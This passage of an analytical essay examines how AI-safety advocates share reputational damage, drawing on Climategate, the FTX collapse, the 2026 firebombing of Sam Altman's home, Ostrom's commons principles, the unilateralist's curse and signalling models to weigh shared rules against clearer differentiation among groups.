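*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in Americans' trust in scientists, belief in climate change and sense of its risks. An earlier working paper with the same title used a survey from December 2009 and January 2010, soon after the Climategate emails came out. It attributed a significant loss of trust to the affair, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists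 more than any other source on global warming.

*Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, suggests much less harm to trust. On environmental questions, 72% of Americans trusted scientists at least moderately in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. In June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing something about the emails, and 71% of those couldn't recall any details. Only 9% of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

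These findings can be reconciled. Two surveys 14 years apart can miss a fall and a recovery in between, and a question about "at least moderate" trust misses people who went from a great deal of trust to a moderate amount. If the 9% all came from the third who remembered the affair, more than a quarter of that group drew a conclusion about climate scientists in general. But some of them must have distrusted climate scientists already, so the emails can't have changed all their minds.

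Climategate probably did real damage to climate scientists' reputation for a while, mostly among people who were already inclined to think badly of them. Most of the public either never heard about the scandal or soon forgot what it was about. The damage could still matter in politics, because a senator whose voters are mostly conservative has to worry about what conservatives think, even if average opinion nationwide has hardly moved.

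### FTX and effective altruism

Effective altruism is the closest case to AI safety, at least socially, because it has supplied many AI safety groups with money and staff. Its most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Very few effective altruists helped run FTX, so their losses are a fair test of whether one member's fraud harms the rest of a movement.

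Surveys of the general public found little sign that FTX's collapse had hurt effective altruism's reputation. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism introduced a summary of them, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, in June 2023. About 99% of the Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to the movement were positive, perhaps slightly more so than before. Only 13 of the 233 students who had come across the movement mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

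Most of the public had never heard of effective altruism, so a scandal could do little to its public reputation. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* put the share who had really heard of it at between 1% and 3%, depending on how strictly one checks. The few people who knew about both effective altruism and FTX had much lower opinions of the movement than people who knew only about the movement. The gap was about 1.5 standard deviations, more than ten times as large as the shifts in the climate protest experiments. This estimate is very uncertain because so few people knew about both, and they may have been unusually critical to begin with.

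Members reacted much more strongly than the public. In a December 2022 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, members' satisfaction with the movement fell by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Among the 951 who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% had become more satisfied. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

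The Centre's summary said the crash had not affected attitudes much overall, a result that an organisation in its position would have wanted. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) objected four months later and looked at what people had done since. Giving What We Can, which collects pledges to give away a share of one's income, was receiving about 70% fewer new pledges. The movement's newsletter had gone from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153. By September 2023, about 20% fewer people were donating through the movement's funds than a year before. The article also noted that the summary had left out a survey result in which 38% of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism.

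The decline may have had causes other than distrust. FTX's foundation was supposed to become one of the movement's largest funders, and when it closed, there was less money for events and recruitment. Several other controversies followed within months. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also part of the movement, showed no large fall. Lack of money doesn't explain very well why existing subscribers would cancel a free newsletter, if that is what happened. The figures give only the net change, so some of the decline may reflect fewer people signing up.

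Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputation of other effective altruists mainly among members, donors and possible recruits, who were paying attention. Polls of the public showed almost no damage. In its summary, the Centre also reported hearing that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, although it offered no data on this and suspected some exaggeration. People in AI safety have most reason to worry about these small, well-informed audiences, whose views a national poll would barely measure.

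### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. It started a small fire and hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Federal prosecutors charged him with firearm and explosives offences.

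His only known tie to an AI safety group was through PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports PauseAI's account. He had joined about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and had no other involvement with the group. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, as the group says it normally does after a ban, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

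PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack and said they wanted Altman and his family to be safe. Lozano and Oyekanmi report no connection between the institute and the suspect. Groups don't normally put out statements about crimes they had nothing to do with, which suggests that both expected people to blame them. Responding to a stranger's crime also took some of their time, which was a small harm.

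The press connected the suspect with the wider group. The headline on Lozano and Oyekanmi's article calls him "a 20-year-old AI doomer", a word super PACs also use for people who want AI companies to report safety incidents. The Decoder first described him as apparently a follower of PauseAI, then added the group's denial in an update. Both descriptions are defensible, since he feared extinction and posted on the server. But someone who saw only the headlines would learn that an "AI doomer" had tried to burn down a house, perhaps without learning that the groups most often called doomers had condemned the attack.

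Altman, who had the most reason to be angry, did not name any of these groups in his first response. He linked the attack to a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, which he called "incendiary", a word he later regretted. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics. His request applied to people who warn about extinction, but also to journalists and to the AI companies that were fighting each other at the time.

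All of this evidence shows who assigned blame, but it doesn't show that anyone lost support. Opponents and headline writers can blame a group without persuading any voters. To measure a loss of trust, pollsters would have to ask the same question about the same groups shortly before and after 10 April. They would also need to compare people who had heard about the attack with people who had not, because the *New Yorker* profile and a dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon were in the news at the same time.

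Ordinary polls could easily miss the effect. Suppose a third of the public heard about the attack, about as many as remembered Climategate, and a tenth of those people came to distrust everyone who warns about AI. Trust would fall by 3.3 percentage points, or over eight million people in a country with more than 250 million adults. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 points, so the drop would look like chance.

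Later events give only weak evidence of the attack's effect. By September the heads of the largest AI companies, including Altman, were backing slower development, and a senator was promising a bill to pause it. The attack evidently hadn't made the subject too disreputable for them to take up. PauseAI may still have lost some volunteers or invitations because of it, but nobody could tell that from Altman's position in September, after a summer in which AI itself had given people so much to worry about.

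### From accidents to opinions

An accident reveals something about how a company runs its plants, and a rival that uses the same equipment may well have the same weakness. A fraud shows that a field's checks failed, so other bad work may have got through them too. But a crime by a man who posted on an open forum reveals almost nothing about whether METR's tests are accurate. The chemical results do apply to the firebombing in one respect, because a company or government office may respond to a threat by keeping everyone out, as insurers did after Bhopal, even if it doesn't believe everyone is dangerous.

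An extreme opinion is harder to classify, because nothing has gone wrong yet when someone states it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said openly for years that everyone will die, so if he repeats it to an interviewer, listeners who already know his view learn very little. The effect should be larger on people who are new to the subject. Barnett and King quote research on risk by Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train crash can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because everyone understands trains, while a small incident in an unfamiliar system may look like a sign of worse to come. AI safety is still unfamiliar to most voters, so the first advocate they hear may strongly influence how they see the others.

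A failed forecast looks more like a retracted paper, so the speaker's honesty matters. When a paper was retracted for an honest mistake, neighbouring papers lost no citations on average. If audiences for AI warnings behave like biomedical scientists, a sincere prediction that turns out wrong should do other advocates much less harm than a claim the speaker knew was exaggerated. On this evidence, defenders of restraint should worry more about someone who oversells an experiment to get views, even if the claim is milder, than about people like Yudkowsky, who say alarming things and plainly mean them and who tend to worry these defenders most.

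Critics often deny that the sincere speakers are sincere. David Sacks and Marc Andreessen have suggested that people warn about AI because it pays, and many people on the left think the warnings are a sales pitch. Climategate shows that an accusation of dishonesty can reduce trust even when investigators reject it. So an opponent who wants a failed forecast to hurt the whole group's reputation would do better to call it a lie than a mistake. Advocates who can show they gave something up, as Jacob Coxon did with his shares, are harder to attack this way.

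Forecasts also differ from retracted papers in that no editor withdraws them. A claim about extinction by 2036 may stay open for ten years, while critics treat it as refuted and supporters treat it as confirmed. The retraction results give no reason to think this uncertainty reduces the harm to others, because papers with doubtful findings harmed related papers at least as much as papers with plainly false findings did.

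How much a bystander loses probably depends most on how close it is to the culprit. Companies in the same line of business lost more than other chemical companies, the most similar papers lost the most citations, and effective altruists thought much less of their own movement after FTX while the public barely noticed. By this reasoning, Stop AI's conduct threatens PauseAI most, then other campaigners, and METR much less. But closeness can depend on how the public groups organizations. BMW was a separate company from Volkswagen with a famous name of its own, and it still lost sales because buyers cared that both were German. If "doomer" becomes the word voters use, they will associate METR with Stop AI more closely than METR's work would suggest.

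Some bystanders gain. When a paper was retracted, older papers it had cited on the same topic received 6.1% more citations afterwards, apparently because scientists who stayed in the field went back to work they could still rely on. Some buyers who gave up on Volkswagen likewise bought a BMW. An official who has to decide whether a new AI model is safe to release still needs advice after a well-known advocate has been proved wrong, and may turn to METR. A voter doesn't need to replace the advocate and can stop listening.

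## Whether a shared reputation can be protected or divided

People who warn about AI could try to avoid blame for one another's mistakes in two ways. They could agree on rules that protect the trust they share, much as some fishing villages protect their fish, but rules help only if advocates can stop each other from doing damage. Or they could make themselves easier to tell apart, so that a voter who dislikes Stop AI doesn't hold it against METR. This works only if the audience is willing to look at how they differ.

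### Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for a long time. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she explains that she first looked for particular rules that led to success, but these varied too much from place to place. She instead identified eight broader principles that the lasting systems had in common, and AI advocacy meets few of them.

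| Principle | Among people who warn about AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Missing, since anyone can speak and each audience decides who counts as a "doomer" |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Difficult, since protest groups would give up the most and gain the least |
| Most users can help make the rules | Possible inside one organisation, but the field has no assembly |
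| Users, or people accountable to them, monitor conduct and the resource | Public statements are easy to watch, but trust is hard to measure |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Criticism, then expulsion, with little in between |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Mostly arguments on internet forums |
| The government lets users make their own rules | Largely met in democracies |
| Layers of organisation for large resources | Met inside some groups, such as PauseAI |

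Ostrom reports a review of more than 100 studies. Two-thirds of them found that robust systems followed most of the principles and failed ones did not. The studies concern natural resources, so they are only suggestive about a reputation.

The worst problem is that a shared reputation has no boundary. A village can protect its fish from a boat by banning it from the fishing ground, but an AI group can expel people only from itself, as PauseAI US did with the founders of Stop AI. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as director of public engagement. According to Transformer, it parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He now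 runs a nonprofit that warns ordinary people about extinction. The Center protected its own name, but anyone who thinks of "doomers" as one group will still count Sherman among them.

PauseAI can govern its reputation because it owns its name. The organisation works in more than 15 countries and licenses the name to national chapters, which run their own affairs but have to follow a common code of conduct. If a chapter breaks the rules, PauseAI can withdraw the name, but nobody has that control over the word "doomer".

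Ostrom's laboratory experiments give more hope for informal agreements. Eight participants could each put tokens into a shared resource that paid less per token as the total rose. If they all acted in their own interest, they were predicted to put in 64 tokens in total, though 36 would have earned the group much more. Groups that could not talk put in more than 64. Letting them talk face to face raised earnings a great deal, although nothing enforced their promises. They saw only the total, so they never learned who had broken a promise and could only scold the unknown culprit. When participants could pay to fine each other but had not discussed it, the fines used up the gains, and some people fined others for revenge. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum.

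The leaders of a dozen policy groups in Washington could probably reach a similar agreement informally, but it would bind only them. If audiences judge everyone who warns about AI risk largely by the worst among them, one person who never joined can undo the agreement. A large donor might try to bind more people by making grants conditional on a code of speech, but field experiments in Colombia suggest that this could backfire. Villagers who faced an outside rule with occasional inspections took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had only been allowed to talk to each other.

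The closest real example of protecting a shared reputation is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which reduced the harm that members' accidents did to other companies without making members any cleaner. Andrew King, who co-wrote the study of those accidents, has compared the programme with other industries' schemes. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he concludes that such schemes need credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, open information and third-party checks. He also worries that they attract "undue credence". A code for AI advocates could likewise make officials trust the advocates more without making them more accurate, which would benefit the advocates but leave officials worse off.

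Policing speech can also look like collusion. David Sacks already talks about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and a leaked list of approved phrases would be his best evidence yet that one exists. A published rule about accuracy, such as one requiring a source for every experiment and a probability for every forecast, would be much easier to defend than a private agreement about tone.

### Why the boldest estimate decides

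Without enforcement, advocates still face the unilateralist's curse, in which the most confident person decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare the curse to an auction. The winner is usually whoever values the prize most, and that person has often overestimated its value.

Suppose V is the true value of a public statement to the common good, and is negative if the statement does harm. Each of N advocates estimates V with some independent error and speaks if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

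1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the statement's true value, V, is −1 and the errors in advocates' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone advocate has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the statement would help. The chance that at least one advocate makes this mistake rises to 50% among four and 82% among ten. Among 50 it is almost certain, because the highest of 50 estimates typically exceeds the truth by more than two standard deviations. If those 50 people averaged their estimates, they would almost certainly see that the statement does harm.

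Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. One method is to ask what the statement would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one version of their model, each of four people should speak only if they estimate the statement's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. Another method is to hold a vote, or to imagine one and follow the likely result. A person can still believe that the majority is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief.

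Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that majorities are sometimes wrong about important things, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the vote could include outsiders, who might have backed Ellsberg.

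*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues against a general rule of deference because loyalty, career concerns and fear of punishment already suppress too much dissent. This seems right about AI companies. Before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he might well have expected to lose a vote among his colleagues on whether to post his warning, yet Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him the next day. Imagining such a vote requires knowing what other people think, and worried people who hedge in public look as if they would vote against a warning.

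A vote among advocates would also leave out the people who most need the warning. The "common good" in the model is everyone's, so advocates would be wrong to judge a statement only by whether it was good for the movement. A statement could embarrass every advocate in Washington and still give the public true and useful information.

Consulting people without giving them a veto avoids much of this. If an advocate averages their own estimate with those of three independent critics, the typical error halves. The chance of misjudging the harmful statement falls from 16% to about 2%, and the chance that at least one of ten such advocates makes it falls from 82% to 21%. Each advocate also becomes more likely to make a statement that would help. The critics have to be independent, so an advocate whose draft predicts extinction would benefit more from consulting one sceptical economist than three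 friends in AI safety.

### A sentence that rivals could sign

When a statement needs everyone's agreement, the curse works in reverse, because the person who likes it least can block it. The Center for AI Safety got round this by asking people to agree to very little. Its statement of 30 May 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, had 22 words. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble was more than twice as long. It said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement aimed to overcome this.

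Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that the text was kept short to protect its core message (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). The signatories included scientists, the heads of the leading AI companies, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia, but nobody from Meta. Worley (2023) noted in *Statement on AI Risk* that Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed, after declining to sign the letter that asked for a pause.

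A joint statement reduces the scorn each person faces for speaking candidly. In the earlier example, where an audience divided 60 units of scorn among those who spoke, nobody gained by speaking until 20 others had. If 50 people sign on the same day, each receives only 1.2 units, and nobody has to go first.

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, did little to protect its signatories from one another's reputations. Yudkowsky, who wanted to ban large training runs, and Altman, whose company was conducting them, both signed it, so readers could infer very little from a signature about what the signer would do. The statement also didn't stop opponents from treating everyone as extreme. Marc Andreessen's essay about believers in AI risk, published the following month, still brought up airstrikes. Moderates could point to the statement as something respectable, but this helped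 only with readers who were interested enough to look at it.

### Signals that are hard to fake

If advocates can't control one another, the careful ones can try to signal that they are different. The signal works only if it is harder for a careless person to send than for a careful one, and if the audience notices it. Outside checks help because they make the signal harder to fake.

Let B be the trust an advocate would gain if the whole audience noticed the signal, and n the share that actually does. A careful advocate pays c to send it and a careless one pays f to fake it. The signal separates them if

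c < nB < f.

Suppose an advocate gains 10 units from being seen as careful (B), and sending a signal of carefulness takes 2 units of effort for a careful advocate (c) and 6 for someone faking it (f). The signal then works when between 20% and 60% of the audience notices it. Below 20%, careful advocates don't bother to send it. Above 60%, faking is worth the effort, so the signals that get the most attention also need the strictest checks.

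Published forecasts take little effort to make and are easy to check. Suppose an advocate makes 20 predictions about what AI models will do within a year and gives each a 90% chance. About 18 should come true. Someone who is right only 70% of the time would get at least 18 right about 4% of the time, so a legislative aide could learn a lot from one page of results, though few voters will ever read it. The advocate has to publish every prediction in advance, because anyone can look good by showing only the successes. A good record on short-term questions is only indirect evidence about extinction, but it shows that the forecaster is careful, which is mostly what the aide needs to know.

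Peer review gives outsiders a reason to trust scientists, and AI safety researchers often skip it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". The reviews are also often poor, since overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. These are fair complaints about peer review as a way to find errors, but they matter less if its purpose is to show outsiders that someone independent has checked the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", which is a good reason only if those researchers don't need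 outsiders to trust their work.

Real outsiders are also hard to find in a small field. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from organisations with ties to effective altruism. Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, one of AI safety's largest donors. METR's tests may be excellent, but a sceptic would rather hear that from someone less connected to the field.

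Voluntary corrections are easy to check and unpleasant to make, so they are fairly good evidence of honesty. They might also protect other advocates, if honest mistakes spread as little blame among advocates as they did among biomedical papers. An advocate who corrects an exaggeration before a critic finds it makes it easier to believe that the exaggeration was an honest mistake. But a correction may reach few of the people who saw the original claim. If a video has ten million views and its correction has 100,000, at least 99% of the original audience never sees the correction.

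### When a disavowal helps

Most disavowals are weak evidence of what an organisation's members think, because the organisation gives up nothing by making them. PauseAI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home, but any organisation would have done so whatever its members privately thought, though listeners might have concluded a lot from silence. The Center for AI Safety's break with Sherman was more informative, because the Center gave up someone it had just announced with some fanfare and had to admit, in effect, that it had hired him.

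A denial can spread the association it denies. Suppose 20% of an audience already connects a group with a crime, and a public denial changes the minds of a quarter of them, or 5% of the audience. If the denial also makes a tenth of the other 80% suspect the group, that adds 8% of the audience, and more people suspect the group than before. Replying to the reporter who asked about the crime is therefore safer than sending a press release to everyone on the mailing list.

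The order in which a group makes its points may matter too. If people carry their first judgement over to the next, as students did in the German scandal experiment, METR might do better to begin by describing its tests than by saying "not everyone who worries about AI is an extremist". Saying "We aren't doomers" has another drawback, because it accepts that there are doomers and that the word is an accusation, which somebody else then has to answer.

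### Separate names

Using separate names is the easiest way to divide a reputation, but it has worked poorly for PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI. To anyone who doesn't follow the subject, all three names mean roughly "the people who want to stop AI". Even Transformer, which covers AI policy for specialists, described Holly Elmore as the founder of PauseAI's "US branch", although PauseAI US is a separate organization.

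Even people who know that two groups are separate may hold one group's conduct against the other. One person who works on AI policy knew that PauseAI and PauseAI US were separate, but said they would not fund PauseAI, partly because it keeps the same name as PauseAI US, whose treatment of people they object to. Changing its name might have protected PauseAI in a way that legal separation did not.

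Yudkowsky thought "AI safety" had come to include work that had little to do with human survival, so he promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a new name for the whole cause. The phrase's ugliness made it useful as a signal, since no company would put it on a product page without meaning it. But hardly anyone else wanted to use it, and people went on saying "doomer". A more attractive name would probably have caught on faster and then attracted the people he wanted to exclude.

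Shared meeting places make it harder for groups to keep their reputations separate. When LessWrong redesigned its homepage around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Neyman wrote in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* that he was glad for people to read the book but thought the design looked like an endorsement of its message. Someone who posts technical research on the site may seem to endorse the book's message too.

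### The 2025 dispute over sides

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, tried to divide the reputation. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) described two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B wants nobody to race towards it. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 sentence. The institute's new statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the new statement, and none did.

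Tegmark wanted decision-makers to stop asking whether he was "a boomer or a doomer" and to notice that people who called themselves AI safety advocates wanted very different things. One supporter said the statement was "dissolving a conflationary alliance", meaning an alliance that exists only because its members use the same words for different aims. Employees who were afraid to speak first could tell Tegmark privately that they would sign if some number of their colleagues did, such as five or ten.

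Critics objected more to the word "side" than to the distinction. One said that anyone who encourages people to form factions should at least admit to "spending down the epistemic commons", the shared habit of weighing arguments without asking whose they are. Another fitted neither camp, wanting a strong push for global coordination and safety work in case that failed, but not wanting a relatively responsible company to halt on its own. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the framing counterproductive and proposed a different one.

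A missing signature was weak evidence that someone belonged to Camp A. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and a ban might drive the work into secrecy. Someone who had signed in 2023 liked the demand for safety but didn't think public opinion should settle the matter. Tegmark knew of a person at a top company who agreed with the statement but was afraid to sign. A journalist who sorted people by signature would have misclassified all three, or at least classified them in a way they would dispute.

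The division also reduced goodwill. In the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the person who reposted the essay concluded that most of effective altruism's money and influence was in Camp A, and no longer identified as an effective altruist. Supporters of a ban might think the division was worth that loss. If the two camps really want opposite things, an alliance between them mainly helps the one that already has the money.

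### Who would gain

The choice between shared rules and clearer differences depends partly on which account of the harm is right.

| If this view is right | Shared rules | Clearer differences |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint: extreme claims cost everyone | Help little-known moderates most, since audiences judge them by the group | Help evaluators and experts with a record, but few newcomers |
| Candour: hedging costs everyone | Silence the most worried if they cover tone, but help them if they require people to state probabilities | Isolate frank speakers when moderates disown them, but reward those whose forecasts hold up |
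| Contrast: extremists make moderates look reasonable | Take away the comparison if they quieten extremists | Help moderates, especially famous ones |

The loss in the bottom left is probably small for AI, because the climate experiments found little or no benefit to moderates from radical demands made lawfully. The bigger practical problem is with restraint, because the obscure moderates who would benefit most from shared rules are the least able to make Yudkowsky or a protest group follow them.

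Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin the expert credibility that he considers one of AI safety's strongest assets. Experts could protect some of that credibility by publishing forecasts and submitting work to hostile reviewers, without asking anyone else to be quiet. A junior researcher who wants a rule on incident reporting has no record to publish yet. An endorsement may help that person most if it comes from someone outside AI safety whom a legislator already trusts on another subject, such as an insurer or a retired air-accident investigator.
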